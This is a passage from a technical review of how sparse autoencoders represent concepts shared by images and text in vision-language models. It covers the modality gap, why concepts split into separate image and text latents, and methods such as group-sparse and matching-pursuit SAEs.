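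They interpreted the latents using only images. For each latent in a subset of 5,000, a larger VLM described what the activating patches had in common across the five images that activated the latent most strongly. Human judges found 75 percent of a sample of these descriptions consistent with the highlighted patches. Because the method doesn't use text activations, it doesn't define what makes a latent multimodal or measure what share of latents are.

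Some examples nevertheless suggest a link to text. One latent was active on pictures of eating and on the printed word "hungry". When Zhang and colleagues fixed it at a high value and asked for a story about Alice and Bob, the model wrote about a greedy man. Another latent was active on pictures of chairs, but raising it led to a story about a chairman. This latent may be linked to the word "chair" rather than to the furniture, just as pictures of clouds activated a latent for cloud computing.

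These cases are probably not typical. When Zhang and colleagues increased the activation of 100 object latents, one at a time, while the model described a plain white picture, only 11 changed the description. They also found that the strongest latents for a picture often represent simple visual properties such as colour and shape. In a joyful scene, the latent for happiness ranked only 78th, so a comparison of just the top few latents would have missed it.

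### Counting multimodal concepts

In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) re-examined the first 5,000 latents of the same SAE, this time using text samples as well as images. For each latent, a larger VLM wrote one description from the five image samples with the highest average activation and another from the top five text samples. The researchers then embedded both descriptions with the text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, another joint-embedding model, and counted a latent as multimodal if the pair's cosine similarity was above 0.8 under both encoders.

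By this rule, 132 latents were multimodal, 470 visual and 2,291 textual, while the other 2,107 received no label. One multimodal latent was active on pictures of kayaking and on words such as "kayak" and "paddle". The descriptions were not fully independent, because the VLM's input also included the question and answer when it described the image patches, and the image when it described the text. Its instructions were to concentrate on one modality, but the extra information could still have made the descriptions more alike.

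The count depends heavily on the choice of 0.8. It is 223 at 0.7 and only 23 at 0.9. These counts come from 249 latents, presumably those with both a visual and a textual description. The result at 0.8 can therefore be stated as 2.6 percent of all latents examined, 4.6 percent of those with a label, or 53 percent of those with two descriptions.

### Why the shares are not comparable

Only two of the four studies measured a share at all:

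| Study | Model and layer | Training activations | Test for a multimodal latent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 7B (Vicuna), layers 8–24 | Balanced tokens from captioned images | A human finds that the image and text descriptions match | Rises with depth, plotted without stated percentages |
| Lou and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B (Mistral), layer 16; Chameleon-7B, layer 8 | Web documents with images | Active on both kinds of token, or a cosine-based weight | None |
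| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-8B (Llama 3), layer 25 | Images with questions and answers | None | None |
| Lanza and colleagues | The same model and SAE as Zhang and colleagues | The same | CLIP and ALIGN both score the two descriptions above 0.8 | 132 of 5,000 (2.6 percent) |

A human might accept "boats" and "kayaking" as a match even when their CLIP similarity is below 0.8. Requiring only that a latent be active on both image and text tokens is an even looser test, and it depends on sparsity. If an SAE keeps 256 latents per token instead of five, each latent has many more chances to be active on both.

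The number of multimodal latents found in the same SAE depends on the examples used to test it. Among the first 1,000 latents, Lanza and colleagues counted 19 multimodal ones with LLaVA-NeXT's data and 9 with questions about COCO photographs. The choice of tokens may also explain at least part of a larger drop in a speech model. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), 42.6 percent of latents responded to both text and audio at the model's input, but only 2.6 percent did at the last layer, where the sample consisted mostly of text positions.

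The text examples in all these counts also come from samples that contain images, so a latent that activates on a word might be responding to the pictured kayak. None of the counts distinguishes such a latent from one that would activate on the same sentence without the image.

A second training run could produce a different set of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30 percent of the latents were shared. TopK SAEs, the type Zhang and colleagues used, were less stable than those trained with an L1 penalty. More training data may not solve this, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible latents. The share of multimodal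 latents could be stable even if the individual latents are not, but testing this would require applying the same rule to several SAEs trained with different seeds.

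## Why a sparse autoencoder learns separate latents for one concept

In LLaVA-NeXT-8B, Lanza and colleagues found far more single-modality latents than multimodal ones. LLaVA-NeXT may represent a lighthouse in a photograph differently from the word "lighthouse", or it may represent them in much the same way while the SAE assigns them to different latents because that lowers its loss. Most research on this question uses joint-embedding models such as CLIP, which produce one vector per image or caption, so researchers don't have to match hundreds of patches with a dozen words.

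### Aligned embeddings with no latents in common

The simplest measure of the modality gap, the separation between images and texts in activation space, is the difference between their average activations:

Δ = μ_img − μ_txt

A second measure is how well a single flat boundary separates images from texts. In CLIP-type models, such a boundary can separate them perfectly, according to earlier work that Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) review in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*.

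In a split dictionary, most latents respond to only one modality, so matched image-text pairs share few or no active latents. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) defines the term more strictly, as a dictionary in which no image shares an active latent with any text.

Such a dictionary gives zero latent overlap even for pairs whose embeddings are close together. Suppose the lighthouse photograph activates an image latent for lighthouses at 0.8 and an image latent for waves at 0.6. Its caption activates two text latents for the same concepts, also at 0.8 and 0.6. The two lighthouse directions have a cosine of 0.6, as do the two wave directions, and all other pairs of directions are perpendicular. The cosine between the photograph and the caption is then

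0.8 · 0.8 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.6

The Jaccard overlap is 0/4 = 0. A caption about tax law would also have an overlap of 0 with the photograph, so the latents no longer distinguish a matching caption from an unrelated one, although the embeddings do.

Real dictionaries are only partly split. Kaushik and colleagues trained an ordinary TopK SAE with 8,192 latents on CLIP embeddings of COCO and tested it on 10,000 held-out pairs. They found 2,118 latents active only on images, 652 active only on texts, and 5,364 active on at least one image and one text. The last criterion is lenient, since a latent active on a thousand photographs and one caption would meet it.

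Classification is a more demanding test. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of the class names, and SAE latents can be compared in the same way. With a fully split dictionary, every comparison would give zero. In another experiment, Kaushik and colleagues found that the latents of an ordinary SAE classified 30.3 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 68.6 percent for the original embeddings. Random guessing would get 0.1 percent right, so the latents kept a good deal of the match between images and text, despite losing much of it.

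### What one shared latent costs

A simple illustration shows why an SAE would split a concept. Suppose a concept has the unit direction φ in images and ψ in texts, with cosine c between them. Each example contains this concept at strength 1 and nothing else. If the SAE has one latent for both, its best direction lies halfway between them:

w = (φ + ψ) / ‖φ + ψ‖

The component of φ along w is √((1 + c)/2), and the component of ψ is the same. The squared error on each example is therefore

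1 − (1 + c)/2 = (1 − c)/2

With two latents, one along φ and the other along ψ, the error is zero. Each example still activates only one latent.

| Cosine c | Angle | Error with one shared latent | Error with two separate latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 55° | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 78° | 0.4 | 0 |

At c = 0.2, the shared latent fails to reconstruct 40 percent of the squared length of every example. The usual sparsity rules don't discourage separate latents, because they limit how many latents are active on an example, or how strongly they activate, but not how many the dictionary contains.

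Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified SAE that, unlike real SAEs, has no biases and activates only one latent at a time. When the dictionary has at least twice as many latents as there are concepts, and concepts occur rarely enough, giving every image direction and every text direction its own latent minimises the reconstruction loss.

When a dictionary has too few latents to split every concept, common concepts should split first, other things being equal. Suppose lighthouses appear in one example in 1,000, with c = 0.58. Splitting the lighthouse latent reduces the average error by 0.21/1,000, or 0.00021. Using the spare latent for a new concept that appears in one example in 10,000 would reduce it by at most 0.0001. The loss is therefore lower with a second lighthouse latent than with a first latent for the rarer concept.

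Making the dictionary smaller doesn't reliably give each concept a single latent, because an SAE with too few latents merges whichever directions are closest, and these may belong to different concepts. If the directions for photographed lighthouses and photographed church towers had a cosine of 0.7, and those for lighthouses in photographs and in text had a cosine of 0.5, merging the first pair would add 0.15 to the squared reconstruction error per example, and merging the second would add 0.25. The SAE would therefore learn a latent for photographed towers.

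The results of Kaushik and colleagues fit this account fairly well. Doubling the number of active latents in an ordinary SAE from 32 to 64 raised its ImageNet accuracy at every dictionary size. With 32 active latents, accuracy fell from 33.5 to 29.5 percent as the dictionary grew fourfold. Neither trend is strong evidence by itself, because more active latents preserve more information of every kind, and Kaushik and colleagues describe the effect of dictionary size as minimal.

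### A constant offset or different directions

Two different arrangements inside a model could produce directions φ and ψ that are far apart. In the simpler one, the model represents the concept identically for images and text, and then every image has the same extra vector. For example:

- "lighthouse" is (1, 0, 0) in text and (1, 0, 2) in images
- "waves" is (0, 1, 0) in text and (0, 1, 2) in images

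The difference is (0, 0, 2) for both concepts, so a single latent meaning "this is an image" could represent it. The SAE could then use one latent for lighthouses and one for waves in both modalities. With 1,000 concepts, it would need 1,001 latents instead of 2,000, but one more latent would be active on every image. That matters a lot if the SAE activates only five latents per token, and little if it activates 256.

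In the other arrangement, the directions differ concept by concept:

- "lighthouse" is (1, 0, 0, 0) in text and (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) in images
- "waves" is (0, 1, 0, 0) in text and (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) in images

The differences are now (−0.4, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, −0.4, 0, 0.8), which are perpendicular. No single latent can account for both, so each concept needs either a second latent or its own correction.

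Centring would therefore remove only the constant offset. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that the difference in averages accounts for most of the modality gap in joint-embedding models, but not for all of the mismatch between the two distributions. They also note that nearly all earlier attempts to shift the averages together made the embeddings worse at cross-modal tasks.

Even a constant offset between image and text activations can lead an SAE to learn separate latents for one concept, because the SAE computes each latent's score from the full activation, including the offset. Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrate this with a direction for giraffes. In a version with invented numbers, the first coordinate represents giraffes and the second represents modality, so a giraffe photograph is at (3, 5) and its caption is at (3, −5). Two latents have the directions (0.98, 0.2) and (0.98, −0.2),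 and a latent needs a score of at least 3 to be among the top k.

| Latent direction | Score on the photograph | Score on the caption |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.2) | 3.94 | 1.94 |
| (0.98, −0.2) | 1.94 | 3.94 |

The photograph activates only the first latent and the caption activates only the second, so one looks like a pure image latent and the other like a pure text latent. Yet their directions are nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.92 between them, and both are 78 degrees from the modality axis.

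If this effect matters, removing the offset before scoring the concepts should produce more latents shared by images and text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports something close to that for matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before picking the next. Latents picked early capture content specific to one modality, while later ones align concepts that images and text share.

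### Single-modality latents and the bridges between them

Papadimitriou and colleagues measured how far real SAE dictionaries are split by modality in four models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2). For each model, they trained BatchTopK SAEs, which spread a fixed budget of active latents over a batch of examples, on 600,000 COCO embeddings. In every model, the latents' modality scores clustered near 0 (text only) and 1 (images only). Single-modality latents also had almost all the energy, the researchers' term for a latent's average activation.

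The result doesn't depend much on the training run. In SigLIP2, the 512 most active of the 4,096 latents accounted for about 99 percent of the total activation, and these latents stay nearly the same from one run to the next. They stand for things like "red" or "two women". Rarer latents, such as one for yaks, tend to change from run to run.

The researchers also varied the training data from five images per text to five texts per image. Increasing the share of either modality produced more latents for that modality, so the raw counts depend as much on the data as on the model. The most active latents kept roughly the same arrangement throughout. However, every SAE was trained to reconstruct its input under the same sparsity rule. If that objective causes the split, the split would appear in every run, so this stability can't show that it exists in the model itself.

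To see whether the latents' directions encode modality, Papadimitriou and colleagues projected image and text embeddings onto each direction and measured how accurately the result separated the two. An accuracy near 50 percent means that the direction has almost nothing to do with modality. As expected from the giraffe example, many latents scored close to that, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, although they were active on only one modality.

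The finding is weaker for the latents that matter most to the reconstruction. Many high-energy latents separated images from texts almost perfectly. The latents that classified modality at near-chance accuracy often had low energy, and low-energy latents are also the ones that fail to reappear in a new run. This is only a tendency, because some of the energy went to latents that were less aligned with modality.

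If most latents respond to one modality, a photograph and its caption must be connected through different latents. The Bridge Score measures the connection between two latents by multiplying the average product of their activations on matching image-text pairs by the cosine between their directions. In CLIP, a text latent for "banana" has high scores with several image latents, for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut into pieces. Latents in each modality can link to several in the other, so comparing active latents index by index would miss these links.

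If decoder directions have unit length and the SAE has no biases, the dot product of two reconstructions is a sum over all pairs of latents, where each pair contributes the product of its two activations and the cosine between its directions. The sum of all the Bridge Scores therefore equals the average dot product between matching reconstructions. In the lighthouse example, which has one photograph and one caption, the lighthouse pair contributes 0.384 and the wave pair 0.216, which add up to the cosine of 0.6. No latent is active for both the photograph and the caption, so the similarity comes entirely from the angles between different latents' directions.

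### How far apart the directions are

The giraffe example assumes that the model has one direction for giraffes and that the SAE tilts it. Lee and colleagues argue that the image and text directions differ in the model itself, a property they call cross-modal feature heterogeneity. Their evidence is the distance between the directions of matching latents from separate image and text SAEs, which they trained for CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, with 8 active per example.

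Pairs with higher correlation were closer together, but even the best-correlated pairs stayed well apart. A pair of latents for policemen had a distance of 0.50, which is an angle of 60 degrees, and the baseball pair had a distance of 0.42. By the formula above, a shared latent would leave an error of 0.25 for policemen and 0.21 for baseball. The same pattern appeared in larger versions of all four models.

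Using separate SAEs is a strength of this design because each SAE has its own bias, which can absorb the average of its modality. A constant offset therefore need not tilt the directions as it does in the giraffe example. The bias may not absorb the whole average, though, so subtracting the averages beforehand would be safer.

Part of the distance could also come from imperfect matches in meaning. The baseball latents have a correlation of only 0.67, so the image latent may respond to the look of a baseball field while the text latent responds to the word. Variation between training runs could also contribute, but probably only a little for common concepts. Papadimitriou and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.92 between runs for frequent latents, which corresponds to a distance of 0.08, far below 0.42. This comparison is rough because their figure comes from a different SAE and from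 matching latents by direction, which tends to raise the measured similarity.

Lee and colleagues also prove a theorem that any modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept. The theorem is limited because its proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, and that there is no constant offset. Under those assumptions, identical directions would give identical embeddings, so any difference must come from the directions. But real photographs show things that their captions leave out, such as the evening light on a lighthouse, and this alone would separate the embeddings.

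They suggest that the cause lies in CLIP-style training, which raises the similarity of matching image-text pairs. Each concept contributes to that similarity in proportion to how often and how strongly it occurs, so training pushes harder to align the model's two directions for a common concept than for a rare one. If so, the two directions for "person" should be closer together than those for "lighthouse". This would also work against the tendency of common concepts to split first. Plotting the distance between each concept's two directions against its frequency would be an easy way to check.

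### Does the objective create the split?

The best theoretical argument that the SAE is responsible comes from Kaushik and colleagues. They prove that if a split dictionary reconstructs a set of embeddings whose matching pairs are similar, then another dictionary reconstructs the same embeddings with some overlap in every matching pair. It activates at most one more latent per example. For a single concept with c = 0.2, the construction keeps the image latent φ and adds a latent u for what is left of ψ:

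ψ = 0.2φ + 0.98u

The image activates φ, and the text activates φ and u. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the Jaccard overlap has risen from 0 to 1/2.

So the embeddings don't force the dictionary to split. This doesn't show that the model has one direction for the concept, because the construction works here even though φ and ψ are 78 degrees apart. The construction is also very inefficient because it adds one latent for each pair of examples rather than for each concept. Covering COCO's 118,287 images would require 118,287 extra latents, more than fourteen times the 8,192 in the dictionary that Kaushik and colleagues trained. An SAE that avoided this solution would distort the model little, if at all.

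Experiments on synthetic data are more informative because the true directions are known. Dhimoïla and colleagues built data with image-text similarities like CLIP's and 20 active concepts per example. When the shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, an ordinary SAE recovered the true dictionary poorly. Its latents scored 0.29 for matching the true pattern of activations, compared with 0.52 for an SAE with an extra loss term that rewards shared latents. When the directions differed, both SAEs scored about 0.82. This is evidence that the SAE causes the splitting, since a concept with identical directions in both modalities should not need separate latents. However, the scores measure recovery in general, so a low score could reflect errors other than splitting.

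Lee and colleagues ran a similar test and got a more favourable result for ordinary SAEs. When the image and text directions were identical, one SAE for both modalities had lower reconstruction and recovery errors than two separate SAEs of the same total size. When the directions were close but not identical, the single SAE often merged them, even though it had 8,192 latents for 2,048 concepts, enough to keep them apart. Their theorem predicts a split at any angle, but in practice training seems not to produce one when the angle is small, perhaps because many latents in a trained SAE are never active. If this also holds for real embeddings, widespread splitting suggests that the angles there are fairly large.

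On real CLIP embeddings, a single SAE and two separate SAEs of the same total size had almost the same reconstruction error, 0.090 and 0.089. If the single SAE had represented many concepts with directions that compromised between images and text, its error should have been noticeably higher. The similar errors suggest that its latents were already split into an image group and a text group.

The evidence favours a combination of the two explanations. The angles that Lee and colleagues measured are large enough to make splitting worthwhile and hard to attribute to a constant offset alone. But directions with a cosine of about 0.5 still have a lot in common, and when an SAE splits them into separate latents, that similarity shows up as no overlap at all. Zero latent overlap is therefore poor evidence that a model keeps two unrelated concepts.

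This also helps explain a disagreement about where the alignment is located. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute it to pairs of single-modality latents, while Dhimoïla and colleagues, using their modified SAE, find that latents active on both modalities carry all of it. The total similarity to be explained is the same in both cases, but one dictionary divides it among pairs of different latents and the other among latents paired with themselves. The disagreement may therefore come more from the dictionaries than from the models.

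### From embeddings to residual streams

The derivation also applies to VLMs, because it requires only vectors and a sparse dictionary. If a lighthouse has different directions in image tokens and words, a joint SAE with enough latents can lower its loss by learning a separate latent for each. Any offset between image tokens and words can also push latents past the activation threshold in only one modality. Rajaram and colleagues' SAE, which has about five active latents per token, should be much more prone to this than Zhang and colleagues' SAE, which has 256.

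The measured angles come from image and text embeddings, not from a language model's residual stream. Lee and colleagues studied only joint-embedding models and list LLaVA-type models as future work. Papadimitriou and colleagues class AIMv2 as autoregressive, meaning it was trained to predict what comes next, but here too they analysed the image and text embeddings.

We might expect smaller angles in a VLM because the same weights process image tokens and words. CLIP's two encoders share no layers, so only the loss at the end brings their directions together. If a later layer in a VLM has learned to detect lighthouses along ψ, an image token with the direction φ supplies only a fraction c of the signal, and training the adapter or the language model could improve the answers by raising c. But ordinary training doesn't always do this. Kravets and colleagues found that image tokens in Llama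 never came to fit a text dictionary, and that text directions had almost no effect on image tokens in one of their models with an ordinary adapter.

Unlike with joint embeddings, the number of tokens from each modality also matters here. If 98 percent of the training tokens come from images, a shared latent will lie almost exactly along φ. At c = 0.58, it would reconstruct lighthouses in images well but miss about 66 percent of the squared length of the word's activation. Because words are so rare, this adds only about 0.013 to the average error, compared with 0.21 for balanced data. A separate text latent would reduce the error very little, so the SAE is likely to learn a single lighthouse latent that is active on both modalities but describes only the images properly. Training on unbalanced data can therefore make images and text appear to have more in common than they do, while splitting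 a concept into separate latents makes them appear to have less.

The low share of multimodal latents in LLaVA-NeXT-8B is consistent with splitting, but many of the visual latents that Lanza and colleagues counted may represent textures or shapes with no counterpart in text. Computing Bridge Scores between the visual and textual latents would help distinguish split concepts from purely visual ones. This would require pooling each latent's activations over tokens, removing the average image and text activations before scoring, and subtracting the score for mismatched pairs. If a visual latent for kayaks had a strong link to a textual latent for kayaks, the concept would be split between them. A visual latent with no strong links would more likely be purely visual.

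## Training methods that push image and text onto the same latents

Bridge Scores can reconnect a concept after an SAE has split it into an image latent and a text latent. Several groups have instead tried to prevent the split by changing the SAE's loss or how it chooses its active latents. Most studied joint-embedding models, but two studied models that generate text.

### Group-sparse SAEs

Kaushik and colleagues train a TopK SAE on matched pairs and add a penalty for using different latents. Let x be the embedding of an image and y the embedding of its caption, with latent activations z and w. The loss is

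L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

The sum runs over all latents. A latent with the value 3 on the image and 4 on the caption adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the sum. If one latent has the value 3 on the image only and another has the value 4 on the caption only, together they add 3 + 4 = 7.

Suppose the lighthouse photograph has the embedding φ and its caption has ψ, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Then ψ = 0.6φ + 0.8u, where u is perpendicular to φ. The SAE could represent the pair with any of these dictionaries:

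| Latent directions | Photograph | Caption | Squared error | L1 penalty | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | 1 on φ | 1 on ψ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| φ and u | 1 on φ | 0.6 on φ, 0.8 on u | 0 | 2.4 | 1.97 |
| One latent halfway between φ and ψ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.4 | 1.79 | 1.26 |

The first dictionary reconstructs both inputs perfectly with one active latent each, so no other dictionary gives a plain TopK SAE a lower loss. An L1 penalty is also lower for the first dictionary than for the second. The group penalty is lower for the second, where the caption also activates the photograph's latent, at 0.6, and the Jaccard overlap rises from 0 to 1/2.

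With λ = 0.05, the value Kaushik and colleagues chose for CLIP, the total losses are 0.100, 0.098 and 0.463. At this strength, the penalty moves some of the caption's activity onto the image latent but doesn't merge the two latents. Merging them would take a λ more than ten times larger. The second dictionary has a lower loss than the first at any cosine above zero, although at 0.2 (78 degrees) the difference is tiny. A shared latent in a group-sparse SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model has a single direction for the concept.

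Kaushik and colleagues also hide a random 20 percent of the latents at each training step, using the same mask for both inputs. When the mask hides the text latent for lighthouses, the image latent may be the best one left to represent the caption, so training makes it respond to captions too.

On held-out COCO pairs, the number of CLIP latents active on at least one image and one text rose from 5,364 in the plain SAE to 6,987 with the penalty and 6,909 with both the penalty and the mask. The number active only on images fell from 2,118 to about 600 in both versions. For SigLIP2, tested on a different set of captioned images, the full method more than doubled the number of shared latents, from 3,206 to 6,972. About 90 percent of that net increase came from latents that were never active in the plain SAE. Single-modality latents fell only from 3,824 to 3,441, so the full method mostly added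 shared latents alongside the single-modality ones.

Kaushik and colleagues don't report the reconstruction errors, so the effect on reconstruction is hard to judge. They chose the mask so that it explained about as much variance as the penalty alone, but that comparison doesn't show how much the penalty itself worsens reconstruction.

Their SAE also has a separate bias for each modality, while the standard SAE they describe has one bias for both. Separate biases could prevent some splitting on their own by absorbing the offset between images and texts, so it is uncertain how much of the gain comes from the penalty. Testing a plain SAE with two biases would show this.

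### When the loss rewards overlap

An SAE trained to use the same latents for matched pairs will probably do so regardless of the model's own concepts, so the loss itself could produce the higher count of shared latents. Three checks help test for this, but none is conclusive.

High overlap on held-out image-text pairs shows that the SAE hasn't just memorised its training pairs. But it could still have learned to activate the same few latents on every input, which would also produce high overlap on new pairs.

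Shuffling the image-caption pairs would show whether the penalty also raises overlap between unrelated images and captions. Suppose it raises the average Jaccard overlap of matched pairs from 0.10 to 0.40, but also raises that of mismatched pairs from 0.02 to 0.32. The difference is 0.08 both before and after, so the penalty has not increased the overlap specific to matched pairs. One could also shuffle the captions before training. If an SAE trained on random pairs learned as many shared latents as one trained on matched pairs, the penalty would be creating them regardless of content.

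The third check is an intervention. Removing a latent, or adding it to a text's representation, should change an image-dependent result as the latent's meaning predicts.

Kaushik and colleagues counted shared latents on 10,000 held-out pairs but not on shuffled ones. Their classification tests partly make up for the missing comparison, because the right class name has to match a photograph better than the wrong names do. Accuracy rose from 30.3 to 37.3 percent on ImageNet and from 65.7 to 84.2 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten classes. It wouldn't have improved if the penalty had only switched on some latents for every input.

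Both scores are still below those of the original CLIP embeddings (68.6 and 91.6 percent), so the SAE could be recovering alignment that CLIP already has rather than adding any. The result for audio is less clear. Kaushik and colleagues also applied the method to CLAP, a joint-embedding model for audio and text, and the latents identified musical instruments slightly better than the original embeddings did (35.4 against 33.9 percent). Training on pairs may have improved the alignment, or the SAE may have removed some noise.

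They also used a different CLIP model to score each latent by how similar the images and texts that activated it were, giving more weight to inputs that activated the latent strongly. A latent that is active on photographs of dogs and on recipes would score low, even though it responds to both modalities. Many more latents scored well with the group penalty than without it. The second CLIP model isn't a fully independent check, since it was trained on captioned images in much the same way as the first.

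They give a single example of an intervention. They took the text "A peaceful song", increased the latent named "violin", and searched for the closest recording. After a small increase, the closest recording had a violin in the background, and after a larger one, the violin was the main instrument. The latent connects text to sound in this search, but they did not compare it with a plain SAE.

### Choosing latents one at a time

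An SAE can also learn more shared latents without any reward for them. *From Flat to Hierarchical* replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents in sequence:

1. Start with the residual r = x − b, where b is the bias.
2. Find the latent whose decoder direction d has the largest product d · r.
3. Add d · r to that latent's activation and subtract (d · r)d from the residual.
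4. Repeat with the new residual until the chosen number of steps is reached.

In the earlier giraffe example, the photograph at (3, 5) and its caption at (3, −5) activated different latents in a TopK SAE. In matching pursuit, the photograph can first activate a latent along (0, 1) and the caption a latent along (0, −1), both with the value 5. This leaves a residual of (3, 0) for each, so both activate the same giraffe latent next. If the model's image and text directions for giraffes differed by more than a common offset, the residuals would still differ, and the concept could split into separate image and text latents.

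On CLIP embeddings of COCO, the modality scores of ordinary SAEs clustered near 0 and 1. The scores of matching pursuit SAEs were more spread out, with many near the middle. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports similar results for SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. This is better evidence of common structure in the embeddings than a higher count of shared latents from a group-sparse SAE, because the matching pursuit SAE's loss never compares an image with its caption. A modality score near the middle still doesn't guarantee that a latent has a single meaning.

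Matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents, explaining more of the variance in all four vision encoders tested. Its drawbacks are that the steps have to run one after another and that a poor early choice affects all later ones.

### Equal energy in both modalities

The aligned SAE of Dhimoïla and colleagues combines matching pursuit with a reward for overlap. It starts from what they call the Iso-Energy assumption, that a concept shared by images and text has the same average energy (squared activation) in both:

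E[zₖ(image)²] = E[zₖ(text)²]

The assumption is reasonable as a rough guide, but it can fail in both directions. A sky latent might have the value 2 in half of all photographs but in only 5 percent of captions, because few captions mention the sky. Its energy would be 2 in images and 0.2 in text, although the concept is the same. Conversely, a latent could have equal energy in both but represent different concepts, responding to dogs in 10 percent of photographs and to recipes in 10 percent of texts.

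The loss they use avoids the second problem because it compares matched pairs directly:

L = L_SAE − β · (average cosine between z(image) and z(text))

Here L_SAE is the usual loss. If every image had the same latent activations as its caption, the energies would be equal too, so the loss is consistent with the assumption but imposes a stronger requirement. It also rewards overlap more directly than the group penalty does. The group penalty still rises when a latent activates on a second input, though by less than when a new latent activates. Here the extra overlap lowers the loss by itself. If a photograph shows a gull that its caption doesn't mention, the loss could therefore put some pressure on the SAE to activate the gull latent for the caption.

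Dhimoïla and colleagues set the weight β to the largest value that lowered explained variance by less than 0.05, which was around 0.0001. They trained SAEs with and without the extra term on a million embeddings from each of six joint-embedding models. Explained variance fell most for the smaller CLIP model, from 0.859 to 0.837, and did not fall for SigLIP2.

To measure the gain, they divided the image-text alignment that came from latents active on both modalities by the alignment that came from single-modality latents. This ratio increased in all six models. They describe the increase as more than tenfold across the models, but in their figures it is that large only for the smaller CLIP model, where the ratio went from 0.33 to 4.23. In the other five, it grew by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. In SigLIP2 it reached 1.48, which would leave about 40 percent of the alignment to single-modality latents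 if the two parts make up the whole. Their conclusion that shared latents carry all of the alignment is too strong on this measure.

The interventions support a weaker version of this claim. Removing all the single-modality latents hardly changed image-text retrieval in five of the six models, but made it worse in the smaller CLIP model. The extra term can't explain much of this, because the SAEs without it also lost little retrieval performance in those five models. Those SAEs already used matching pursuit, which may have produced most of the useful shared latents.

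A second intervention uses text to modify an image search. Given a photograph of a ruby and the text "is not red but blue", the search should find a sapphire. Adding the whole text embedding to the photograph's embedding moves the query away from the region where embeddings of real images lie. Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the part of the text embedding represented by shared latents, and the query stayed closer to real images in all six models. Performance didn't drop on FashionIQ, a benchmark for this kind of search with clothes. So the shared latents extracted from text can usefully change an image embedding, which co-activation alone wouldn't guarantee.

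On the synthetic data described earlier, the extra term had no effect when the image and text directions differed, so it didn't appear to create false shared concepts. Real captions are messier than the synthetic data because they leave out much of what a photograph shows.

### Structured SAEs inside Qwen2.5-VL

A generative VLM represents an image as many patch vectors, so an SAE has no single image vector to pair with a caption. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) trains SAEs on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. The SAEs reconstruct patches and text tokens in the same way, but the paper's new penalties apply only to patches.

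The method first divides each image into regions. It computes a distance between every two patches from how much they attend to each other, averaged over all layers, and from how far apart they are in the picture. It then merges the closest patches step by step. For latent j and region g, let s be the square root of the number of patches in the region on which the latent is active. The two penalties are

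L_exclusive = (1/N) Σⱼ (Σ_g s)²

L_group = (1/G) Σ_g Σⱼ s

where N is the number of latents and G the number of regions. The first discourages a latent from spreading over several regions. Leaving out the factor 1/N, a latent active on 16 patches of the lighthouse tower costs (√16)² = 16, while one active on 8 tower patches and 8 sea patches costs (√8 + √8)² = 32. The second encourages patches in the same region to use the same latents. One latent covering 16 patches adds 4 before averaging, and 16 latents with one patch each add 16.

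The reconstructions still explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the number of active latents per token fell from 256 to between 180 and 215. The latents also fitted the regions better, with the average overlap between a latent's patches and its best-matching region rising from 0.516 to 0.594 at layer 15. However, the test regions came from the same clustering method as the training regions, so the loss had rewarded this result too.

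The cross-modal results are more interesting because the loss didn't reward them. One language model described the image patches that activated each latent, and another summarised the image and text examples separately and judged whether the two summaries agreed. These are the percentages for the plain and structured SAEs, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Layer | Latents with both an image and a text meaning | Of these, meanings agree | Latents with agreeing meanings |
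|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2 → 72.1 | 29.4 → 33.7 | 22.7 → 24.3 |
| 10 | 77.0 → 48.2 | 32.7 → 36.6 | 25.2 → 17.6 |
| 15 | 68.1 → 40.4 | 32.2 → 34.8 | 21.9 → 14.1 |
| 20 | 65.6 → 54.9 | 30.8 → 31.9 | 20.2 → 17.5 |

Liao and colleagues emphasise the middle column, where agreement improved at every layer. But far fewer latents had a meaning in both modalities, so the overall share with agreeing meanings fell at three of the four layers. The structured SAE seems to produce cleaner latents rather than a larger number of shared ones. Some of the improvement in agreement may also be a selection effect, if most of the latents that stopped counting as multimodal had meanings that disagreed.

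Even with the structured SAE, the image and text meanings disagreed for about two thirds of the latents that had both. One latent is active on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire". Another is active on images of city skylines and on text describing Pomeranian dogs. The meanings agree better for a latent in layer 5, where the images show a tall, ornate clock tower with a pointed spire and the texts repeatedly mention Big Ben.

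### One set of latents with separate decoders

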